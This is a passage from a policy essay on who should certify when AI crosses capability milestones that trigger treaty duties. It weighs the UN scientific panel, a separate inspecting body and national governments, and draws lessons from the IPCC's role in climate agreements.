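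The parties could ask the Panel for a brief on the milestone instead of waiting for one. Its members choose their own topics, so they could agree without a new mandate, and they might, since the Panel has offered to take on new tasks from member states. But they made this offer when discussing the outcomes of the Global Dialogue, which is open to all states, and may not have meant to include requests from a handful of treaty parties. Guterres's proposed framework could lead to a request from more states, although dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports only a call to begin discussions.

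Parties could name the Safety Report in the same way. Its chair can settle the wording alone, and so could reach a yes or no faster than 40 people could, but the parties would then rely heavily on one person.

### Fact or prescription

The main objection to both approaches is that certifying would break the rule against prescribing policy. If a report can trigger limits, the companies affected will see its writers as regulators, whatever their mandate.

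The reply is that the states choose the milestone and the duties, while the Panel reports only whether the milestone has been reached. Its finding would be the same if the agreed duties were trivial. Someone who thinks limits on AI are a terrible idea could consistently accept the finding and argue for leaving the agreement. This reply seems right when the milestone is precise.

Precise milestones are rare, though. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and in the red lines campaign as largely qualitative, capability-based or both. Drafters who borrow these thresholds will leave a lot to the certifier's judgment.

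In the laboratory described earlier, AI agents write 90% of the code, run 70% of the experiments and choose none of the research questions. If the three kinds of work count equally, AI does 53% of the research and the laboratory has crossed a threshold of "most". If choosing the questions counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, AI does 40% and the laboratory has not crossed it. The right weights depend on what the parties fear. Someone worried about speed will care about the experiments, while someone worried about who steers the research will care about the questions.

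The members would also have to decide how sure to be. Suppose they put the probability that AI has reached the milestone at *p*. If they certify, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. If they don't, it is *p* times the cost of a missed milestone. Certifying is the better choice when *p* is greater than

false alarm cost / (false alarm cost + missed milestone cost).

A member who thinks a missed milestone is nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore certify once *p* passes 10%, while one who thinks the two errors are equally bad should wait until it passes 50%. They could agree about all the evidence and still vote differently. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued more generally in 1953 that scientists can't accept a hypothesis without judging how serious a mistake would be.

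Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts whose approval would loosen limits on AI training. He expects that states might reject the council's view because they weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the experts, or are more or less cautious. They would see the council's power as a loss of sovereignty and be less willing to sign an agreement. The council's job is harder than a certifier's, because it has to judge whether the risk has fallen far enough, while a certifier only has to judge what AI can do. But the two jobs become similar if the capability threshold is vague.

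The parties could make most of the value judgements themselves by writing the weights into the agreement, asking the Panel for a probability instead of a verdict, and fixing in advance how high that probability must be. Finke suggests a similar alternative for his council, in which governments would give it specific questions to settle, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

Drafting can't remove the problem completely. Finke notes that conditions that are easy to verify tend to capture the risk less accurately. He thinks that states as frightened of AI as governments were of nuclear war in the 1960s would care more about accuracy. Those states would probably accept a looser definition and leave more of the judgement to the experts. Other states might insist on a formula with exact weights, then find a few years later that laboratories had reorganised their research in ways it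 didn't account for. The Panel would then have to report a number its members no longer believed in, because only the parties could change the formula.

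## The case for a separate certifier

Some people who value the scientific panels would keep them out of certification. The UN Panel and the Safety Report would continue to advise governments, and a separate technical body would do the certifying. That body would have its own staff, the right to inspect laboratories and the authority to make findings that bind the parties.

No separate certifier exists. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, complains that no multilateral organisation has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already test advanced models under voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, and he asks why the other 191 UN members shouldn't have the same assurance. He also warns against delay, because companies and their home governments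 are settling these arrangements between themselves now, and he expects later decisions to extend whatever they settle. Accascina is writing about testing models in general, but a certifier would need the same kind of access.

### What access would allow

Suppose the milestone is that AI agents run most of the experiments at a laboratory. A certifier with access to the laboratory's records could draw 400 recent experiments at random and have its staff check who designed, launched and interpreted each one. If agents had run 70% of the sample, the true share would very probably lie between 65% and 75%, well above half. At an hour per experiment, one person could do the checking in ten weeks, or five people in two, but forty eminent scientists couldn't do it without access to the records.

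The staff would also have to make sure that the laboratory hadn't left experiments out of its records, perhaps by comparing the records with the computing time it used. This would be harder than sampling. The laboratory would also want its trade secrets protected. It might open its files to salaried inspectors who had signed confidentiality agreements, but probably not to the UN Panel, whose members come from at least 20 countries and have other employers.

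### The September call

The most prominent government proposal for an institution with some of these powers came on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the declaration published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
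- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The official list has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland appears twice because both Stubb and the prime minister signed. Press reports of 21 countries plus the Commission count Finland twice, and dpa-AFX's figure of 22 countries also counts the Commission as a country. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France are not on the list, as the Hindustan Times pointed out.

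The signatories did not define any thresholds or say who would determine whether AI had crossed one. Their phrase "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into laboratories, or just publishing methods for others to use. In the Finnish press release (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026), Stubb spoke of international bodies, in the plural, that would follow the verification of standards. On that reading, national institutes or hired evaluators might do the measuring, the institution might certify the result, and governments might then meet to decide what to do.

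An institution that could only call a meeting would have a fairly easy job, because it could act on weak evidence and a false alarm wouldn't stop anyone's training run. If an unnecessary meeting is a hundredth as bad as a missed milestone, the institution should convene governments as soon as it puts the chance that AI has reached the milestone above about 1%. However, governments might meet and decide nothing.

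Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a new body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN system. SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져* reported that he wanted to keep other options open so that people wouldn't reject the idea just because it involved the UN. Støre also made the comparison with the IAEA, Anews reported, but he hoped that the G7 and G20 would take up the issue too because they are more focused than the UN. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) that he opposed global control of AI.

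There are good reasons to doubt the nuclear comparison. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a summary of an analysis in *Foreign Affairs*, points out that inspectors can track and account for nuclear material, whereas people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. Private companies also do most of the work on AI, and no disaster on the scale of Hiroshima has made its dangers undeniable. The ease of copying is a serious problem for a certifier that has to find hidden laboratories, but it matters much less for one that audits the records of a few known companies, because checking who did the research doesn't require knowing where every copy of a model has gone.

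Guterres welcomed the two leaders' initiative and "noted" the request for an institution, according to dpa-AFX. Diplomats use that word to acknowledge a proposal without endorsing it, but some press reports mistakenly presented the proposal as his own. In November he asked for "credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems", Xinhua reported, but didn't name a body. At the Security Council he treated the Panel's evidence and verification as separate matters. That fits a separate certifier better than an enlarged Panel, though he didn't say so himself.

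### The Paris declaration

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about fifty participants in Paris, including the US Treasury secretary and Bengio, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting produced the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. The text published the next day by the Government of the Netherlands lists nine signatory countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Only five of them had also joined the September call. The text also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

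The number of signatories grew. An announcement from the Canadian prime minister's office, reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), listed six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations. Two weeks later Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, dpa-AFX reported. He also argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to sell in signatories' markets. That requirement would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate with evaluators, but the signatories haven't agreed to it.

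The signatories were most specific about evaluation. Their common framework would include shared technical standards, and they agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. A certifier could use that repository to compare laboratories, which is hard when each chooses its own tests.

They were much vaguer about access. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices, so a company could refuse an evaluator and still claim to have kept its commitment. Governments' promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers may be more useful, because few people besides employees could tell a certifier about experiments missing from the records.

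The declaration welcomes the September call but contains no capability thresholds and mentions neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report. It doesn't name individual security institutes, but it recognises the role of their network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in making test results more comparable and accessible. Under the declaration, national institutes and independent evaluators would do the measuring, national authorities would judge whether companies meet safety standards, and each government would decide how to respond. Nobody would certify a milestone on behalf of all the signatories.

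### Designs for a body with more power

Scholefield, Martin and Barten's draft treaty would give the network of institutes much more power. If training a model used more than a set amount of computing power, audits would cover the model, its information security and the company's governance. A pause would depend on whether the auditors found the risks unacceptable.

Computing power is far easier to certify than an ability. A run on 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, performs 10^20 operations a second and passes 10^26 after a million seconds, or about 12 days. Anyone with reliable records of the chips and the running time can calculate the total. But the total measures what went into the model, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so a computing threshold would become less meaningful unless the parties kept revising it.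 Scholefield and colleagues use such a threshold only to choose which models to audit, and leave the harder judgement to the auditors.

In that treaty the developers and auditors measure, and the network both certifies and decides whether to pause. Combining certification with the decision to pause saves time, because governments don't have to meet before a dangerous training run stops. But civil servants would then be halting projects worth billions, some of them in their own countries, and a government that opposed a pause could pressure its own institute. China was not among the network's founding members in 2024, so it would have to join, or the parties would need another arrangement for Chinese laboratories.

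The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, whose work led to the UN Panel, considered a stronger institution in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It did not recommend an international AI agency at that point, but it thought states might need an institution with powers to monitor, report, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Such an institution would presumably measure capabilities, certify when a threshold has been crossed, and carry out at least some of the consequences itself, under rules that states had agreed.

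The advisory body recommended creating the Panel immediately and left the stronger institution for later, if the risks became more serious, so it apparently saw them as different kinds of body. However, it did not say how serious the risks would have to become to trigger that step, or who should certify that they had. The UN Panel could reasonably report on whether the risks have become more serious, since that is ordinary assessment, and governments would then decide whether to start building the institution.

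A more recent proposal comes from a company. In late November OpenAI suggested that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each in a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends basing these thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th of *N* words that actually occur, then

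perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. A certifier could calculate perplexity with little judgement if it had the model and a stock of text that no laboratory had used for training, since a model that has memorised the text will score too well. It would also have to score all models in the same units, because laboratories split text into pieces in different ways. The result would be close to a rain gauge reading, with a similar basis risk, because a low score wouldn't show whether agents did most of the research at a laboratory. OpenAI concedes that applying its standards will take some judgement, but doesn't say whose. For now, it measures and publishes its own models' perplexity.

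Britain did not join the September call but signed in Paris. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Independent experts would assess how well companies manage their risks, and the UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international technical standards. These standards could help a certifier, but the G20 has no permanent secretariat that could take on that role.

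### What certifying would do to the scientists

If a finding would cost a laboratory $5 billion in delayed training and lost customers, the laboratory could justify spending up to $100 million to lower the chance of that finding by two percentage points. Nobody now has a reason to spend anything like that on the wording of a UN Panel report. Advocates of a separate certifier worry that if the Panel certified milestones, the resulting pressure would damage its assessments as well as its certificates.

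Certifying thresholds would also affect appointments to the Panel. If its next members were going to vote on whether a laboratory had crossed a threshold, governments would start proposing candidates they expected to vote their way, and a good specialist in AI and education might lose a seat to someone whose views on AI research suited those governments.

The Panel would probably also learn less if it certified thresholds. It relies on people in laboratories choosing to talk to it, which is easier when a careless remark can't harm their employer. Once it could, company lawyers would want to read every reply. The Panel's members might also write less candidly. Frank discussion of a measurement's limits helps readers understand the state of the science, but members would know as they drafted it that a company contesting a finding would quote it as evidence that the finding was unreliable.

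Certifying thresholds could also damage the Panel's work on other subjects. A government that rejected a finding about one of its laboratories would have reason to discredit the whole Panel, including its work on health and child safety. If it succeeded, countries with no advanced laboratories, which may depend most on shared evidence, would lose a trusted source because of a dispute between richer countries.

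No AI panel has yet made a finding that cost anyone billions, so these are all predictions based on incentives. I find the point about laboratories saying less the most convincing, because it doesn't assume that anyone behaves badly.

Separation protects the scientists only if the certifier collects its own evidence. If the certifier declared the milestone reached whenever the Panel's report seemed to support it, companies and governments would pressure the Panel over its report. In the crop insurance example, a dishonest farmer would bribe the person who reads the gauge rather than the calculation agent, who only adds up the figures.

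### Whether a new body would do any better

A new certifier would face the same pressure. The $100 million is worth spending whoever makes the finding, and a body that only certifies has no other work to fall back on if governments lose confidence in it. States would also negotiate its budget, director and rules knowing how a finding could harm their interests. Many qualified staff would come from the laboratories and might hope to return.

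A new certifier would also start with less standing than the Panel. A government could dismiss its first unwelcome finding as the opinion of an unknown office. If some members of the UN Panel then publicly disagreed with the finding, each government could cite whichever body suited it. This objection to a separate certifier seems right about the pressure it would face. It is weaker on access and staff, because the Panel lacks both and a new certifier's founding agreement could provide them.

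A new body could also build some credibility before its findings had consequences. The parties could set a series of lower milestones with no duties attached, such as agents running 10%, 25% and 40% of the experiments at a laboratory. The certifier would then have to confirm several crossings while nobody had much reason to fight it. A record of only negative findings would show very little about whether it could do this. Critics could examine its methods each time, and the UN Panel could review them in its ordinary reports without ruling on any particular laboratory. The main drawback is that if progress is fast, AI may pass all the milestones before the new body has hired its staff.

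Normally, only the government of the country where a laboratory operates can force it to open its records. Unless the United States and China agreed to take part, a certifier set up by the September or Paris signatories could therefore examine most of the leading laboratories only with the companies' permission.

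## The case for leaving the judgement to governments

An international certifier would need access to American and Chinese laboratories, and neither government has offered it. American officials reject international control of AI outright. They want each government to judge for itself how capable AI has become, and to talk to other governments where that helps. China says the UN should have a central role in governing AI, but it doesn't seem to have proposed that the UN certify when capability thresholds have been crossed.

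American officials do not appear to have discussed certifying capability thresholds, so their view has to be inferred from what they have said about bodies with much less power than a certifying panel would have.

### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly had created the UN Panel without a vote, but the United States requested a vote on appointing the Secretary-General's 40 nominees on 12 February 2026. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reported that Russia, China and European allies of the United States were among those in favour.

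The US representative, speaking "with sovereignty in mind", called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to do either, so her objection makes more sense as a worry about what it might become. Giving it the power to trigger limits on training would be a large step in that direction.

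Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. Trump repeated the point at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, saying the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (*Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, The Daily Jagran, 2026). SI, or "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI. Fox News reported the same day that Trump had said both he and President Xi Jinping wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Trump's two remarks are compatible if he meant national regulations.

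### Why a leading state would refuse

The sovereignty argument is fairly weak against a treaty that a state signs freely and can leave. It is stronger when the treaty is vague, because a government might have to explain to its voters why it stopped a project to comply with someone else's interpretation.

Secrecy is a harder problem. The US and Chinese governments both treat AI models that can break into computer systems as security matters. In June the US suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, and Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). The laboratory records a certifier would read may also explain how to build the next model. Inspectors could work on site and take away only a tally, but they would remember what they had read. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury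 secretary, who leads the AI talks with China, told Congress in September that Chinese developers copy American models by a method whose name he called a polite word for stealing (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). His government is unlikely to admit inspectors China helped choose.

Some distrust of the UN concerns who sits on its bodies. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained from the February vote on appointments because it thought the expert nominated by Russia had a possible conflict of interest, given close ties to Russian state institutions. Britain voted for the appointments but asked the members to agree on and publish a procedure for handling differences of opinion. A hostile government would want far stronger safeguards from a panel that certified threshold crossings than Britain, a friendly one, wanted from a panel that only writes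 reports.

Another reason is the fear that rivals will use a finding to slow the leading country down. Guterres defended the Panel as a way for all states to engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity (Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026)). A country that is ahead has little reason to want that. In May, Bessent said the United States could hold talks with China on AI "because we are in the lead", and doubted that the same discussions would happen if China were that far ahead (Avcioglu (2026), in *US can hold AI talks with China*).

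The fear is reasonable for some kinds of limit. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China when a certifier finds that an American laboratory has reached the milestone, and the resulting limits last nine months. If the limits set a ceiling on ability, China reaches it after six months and draws level. If they stop all training in both countries, the United States is still six months ahead when they end. Washington would therefore have more reason to object to a ceiling, and Beijing to a freeze. Even an honest certifier's finding would trigger limits that favour one of them.

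Finally, national testing bodies know more than any international panel. Bessent said federal agencies had been examining AI models for more than five months. These agencies can handle classified material, and laboratories have reasons to cooperate with the government that regulates them. The argument seems right about American models, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide whether to believe the Americans. It also applies less well to Chinese laboratories. US agencies can test any model that a Chinese company releases for download, but they can't learn from those tests how much of the company's research its AI agents do.

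### The White House Accord

The voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House on 29 September leaves the judgement more to the companies than to the government, because the outside auditors and board committees that will check compliance are not public officials. A company that disagreed with its auditor could also carry on without breaking any law.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the signatories, wants the government to have more power than this. On 30 November he asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, in case AI starts to improve itself beyond human control. A waiting period deals with the same danger as the research automation milestone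 without anyone having to certify an ability. An official would need to know when the period started and whether the company had used the model to train another since.

Amodei said Anthropic had delayed one of its training runs by at least six weeks. He called that delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A waiting period that covered only American companies would also set them back somewhat against Chinese competitors. His proposal would have the US government judge US companies, but leaves open who would judge the others. The proposal may have a better chance than it did a few months ago, because the Democrats won heavily in the midterm elections.

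### The dialogue between the United States and China

Washington also chose to talk to Beijing directly. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would begin by November. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses the ordinary term, "artificial intelligence".

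Differences in how people use "superintelligence" could matter to anyone drafting a treaty trigger. Researchers usually use the term for AI that far surpasses people, which would be a capability milestone. The Trump administration applies it to existing AI, so a treaty set to take effect at "super intelligence" would already be in force under its usage.

The Chinese and US governments also differ on which of their AI dialogues was the first. China's commerce ministry says it took place in September, as part of trade consultations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The US administration described the November talks as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

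It is unclear whether the November round took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

There is no public sign that the two sides have discussed capability thresholds. On 10 November Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier suggested they might discuss how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities beyond governments. In an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued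 that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to thresholds, because such duties usually depend on how capable the system is.

The incident channel is already a simple kind of trigger, since an incident requires one government to tell the other. But the Greek technology site InfoCom noted in September that nobody had specified which incidents would count or what each side would share. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). For now, each government decides whether its own incident is serious enough to report. That may be good enough for a warning, which puts little burden on the sender, but it would work much worse if an alert obliged the sender to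 stop training.

An understanding on military AI has a similar gap. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", a much narrower rule (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

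### China's position

China voted for the Panel's members in February and belongs to the bloc of developing countries that regretted the American request for a vote. After the September summit, its foreign ministry called the talks with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said the UN should have the central role in a fairer system. The Egyptian news site El Balad, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that China and the Netherlands jointly backed a UN role in governing military AI in November. Another UN body would have to take on that role, since the Panel's terms cover only civilian AI.

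China's support for the UN doesn't mean it would support a certifier. In February its representative asked the Panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less AI expertise, as a "core issue", and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The representative did not ask the Panel to measure what the leading systems can do. China has so far given up very little by supporting the UN track, because the Panel can't inspect a Chinese laboratory, and supporting it lets Beijing appear more cooperative than Washington. It is much harder to predict how China would respond to a request for a laboratory's records. It would have good reason to be suspicious, because the United States has again tightened its chip controls, which have reportedly slowed some Chinese models.

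### Whether two rivals can certify each other

Most of the leading AI models come from these two countries, so a finding that both reject would change little inside the laboratories. This is the best reason to let governments make the judgement. Any limits would need governments' consent anyway, and they would find it harder to disown a finding they had made themselves.

But each government's word about the other is poor evidence. Suppose a third country thinks there is a 30% chance that a Chinese laboratory has reached the milestone, and Washington then announces that it has. If Washington would say so 90% of the time when it was true, and 60% of the time when it was false because it wants limits on its rival, the third country should raise its estimate only to

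(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%.

A neutral certifier that was equally good at spotting a real crossing, but raised a false alarm only 10% of the time, would raise the estimate to 79%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible set gives the same ordering. A denial from Beijing would be even weaker evidence. If Beijing would deny a real crossing 80% of the time, its denial lowers the estimate from 30% to about 26%.

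The exception is when a government admits that its own laboratory has reached the milestone. If it knows that limits will follow, it is probably telling the truth. Two rivals could therefore agree that the duties start when either admits a crossing or when both countries' testing bodies reach the same finding. Few people would doubt such a trigger when it went off, but that might not happen until long after AI had reached the milestone.

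The Cold War offers some support for both sides of this argument. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles for years without a neutral certifier, largely by watching each other from satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and Washington said it broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The treaty had a joint commission for such disputes, but Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989. A threshold such as the share of a laboratory's research done by AI agents would be harder to verify because satellites cannot observe it, and a six-year delay would be very long in AI.

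A finding that both powers rejected might still have some effect elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML makes advanced chip-making equipment, and a coalition that included the Netherlands could in principle act on a finding by restricting what it sells. The Dutch foreign minister said in November that export controls were his own country's decision, but he was arguing against tighter controls and opposed an American bill that would impose them.

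## What the IPCC did and did not do for climate treaties

The IPCC, created in 1988, is a model for governments that want scientists' help but also want the final say, because its 195 member states approve its main findings before publication. Its reports have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (Reuters, 2026). People who propose an "IPCC for AI" usually have that influence in mind. But no climate treaty gives the IPCC the job of certifying anything, and no one is assigned to certify when warming has passed the 1.5 °C limit, the closest climate equivalent to a capability threshold.

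### How governments and scientists write a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors are unpaid volunteers who review what others have published. A report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Under IPCC procedures (2013), the member governments then decide in a plenary session whether they want the report, and agree on its outline, schedule and budget. Disputes begin at this stage. De Pryck, drawing partly on her observation of plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, notes in *Governmental Approval* that governments have sometimes opposed outlines containing the words "fossil fuel".

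The IPCC's elected officers choose the authors, mostly from people nominated by governments and observer organisations. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review a second draft for at least eight weeks. The authors must describe opposing views with serious scientific support, and they use fixed terms for uncertainty, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Once a report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

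According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), governments "accept" the long technical chapters of an IPCC report as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line. They "approve" the summary for policymakers line by line, in a session that usually takes a week. Delegations often receive its final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens, according to *Politics of Approval*.

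In the session, delegates go through the text with the authors present, and a sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. If a delegate asks for a change, the authors answer whether the chapters support it. If the dispute continues, the chair sends the countries involved to an informal huddle or to a contact group chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that fails, the governments can agree to delete the sentence, or they can record the disagreement in a footnote or the minutes.

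The scientists have some power in these sessions, because a change that they publicly rejected would damage the organisation. De Pryck retells the philosopher John Broome's account of how governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides compromised the next day. Governments won other disputes that year, including one over a graph in a summary for policymakers that grouped countries' emissions by income. They would not accept the graph because it bore on the negotiations for the Paris Agreement.

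Approving an IPCC report makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later, since its own delegate let them pass. No state has endorsed the UN Panel's reports in this way. The IPCC's method would be close to useless for certification, because a sentence saying that AI agents do most of the research at a particular laboratory could pass only if the government hosting that laboratory did not object.

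A threshold finding from an IPCC-style assessment would also come very late. IPCC assessment cycles take six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The IPCC chose its current assessment's authors in August 2025, and governments don't expect the first of the three main volumes before April 2028.

### From the first report to the Kyoto Protocol

The IPCC came closest to drafting a treaty at the beginning. In December 1988 the UN General Assembly asked it to consider, among other things, elements for a possible climate convention, and one of its working groups listed some in the first report of 1990. Another working group was certain that human emissions were raising atmospheric concentrations of greenhouse gases. It calculated that emissions of long-lived gases such as carbon dioxide would have to fall immediately by more than 60% to keep concentrations at their 1990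 level. However, it did not expect to detect the resulting warming unequivocally for a decade or more.

In December 1990 the General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention. Governments moved the policy work into those talks, and the IPCC reassigned its policy group to economic questions, according to *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority*. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992. Its industrialised members accepted only the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels, with no binding deadline. The IPCC's report had helped persuade governments that the problem warranted a treaty, but the scientists' 60% figure had no visible effect on what governments promised.

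The Convention contained a small mechanism that resembles a trigger. It required the parties, at their first conference, to review whether the industrialised countries' commitments were adequate in light of the best scientific information. In Berlin in April 1995 the parties concluded that the commitments were inadequate and agreed to negotiate stronger ones by 1997. The IPCC had supplied a special report on how greenhouse gases affect the climate, but nobody asked it whether the commitments were adequate.

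The IPCC's second full assessment came out at the end of 1995, eight months after Berlin. Its best-known finding was that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". At the Geneva conference in July 1996, the United States said for the first time that it would accept binding targets, and most ministers endorsed the assessment in a declaration. Some states objected, so the conference only took note of the declaration.

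In December 1997 the industrialised countries agreed in the Kyoto Protocol to cut their emissions by about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. They reached the figure by bargaining, with the EU accepting 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%. The IPCC hadn't recommended any of these numbers, and its rule of being "policy-neutral" barred it from doing so. The United States never ratified the protocol, more because it set no targets for China and India than because of the science.

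The second assessment therefore seems to have strengthened a negotiation already under way. The assessment probably mattered most in Washington, where it gave officials who favoured binding targets a finding that other governments had approved.

### How 1.5 °C entered the Paris Agreement

Small island states were asking for a 1.5 °C limit by 2009, when the IPCC had published little about the difference between 1.5 °C and 2 °C. In Cancún in 2010 the parties adopted 2 °C as their goal, but agreed to review it and consider 1.5 °C. For that review they set up a structured expert dialogue, in which delegates questioned more than 70 experts, many of them IPCC authors, between 2013 and early 2015.

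The dialogue was more direct than an IPCC session because governments didn't have to approve the answers. Two facilitators wrote its final report, which came out in May 2015. They wrote that people should treat 2 °C as a "defence line", with less warming preferable, and stop regarding it as a "guardrail" below which warming was safe. They admitted that the science on 1.5 °C was less robust. In December the parties adopted the Paris Agreement, whose goal is to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C.

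The parties had now named a limit that scientists had barely studied, so they asked the IPCC to study it. In its special report of October 2018, the IPCC estimated human-caused warming at about 1 °C and expected it to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. It found that to stay near 1.5 °C, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. It also compared the two limits and found, for example, that tropical coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5 °C and almost disappear at 2 °C.

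The report got a much cooler reception in the treaty talks than in the press. After the line-by-line approval, the US government had the minutes record that its approval was not an endorsement of all the findings. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text that would have "welcomed" the report, because they feared others would use it to call for stricter action, De Pryck writes. The parties, which had requested the report and approved its summary, welcomed its "timely completion" instead.

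Three years later, in Glasgow in 2021, the parties still put the same figures in the treaty record, recognising that limiting warming to 1.5 °C required a 45% cut by 2030 and net zero around mid-century. In Dubai in 2023 they completed the first global stocktake, a five-yearly review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement. The IPCC (2025) describes its 2023 synthesis report as "direct scientific input" to the stocktake, and the parties included the IPCC's updated figures in their decision, with cuts of 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035 from 2019 levels.

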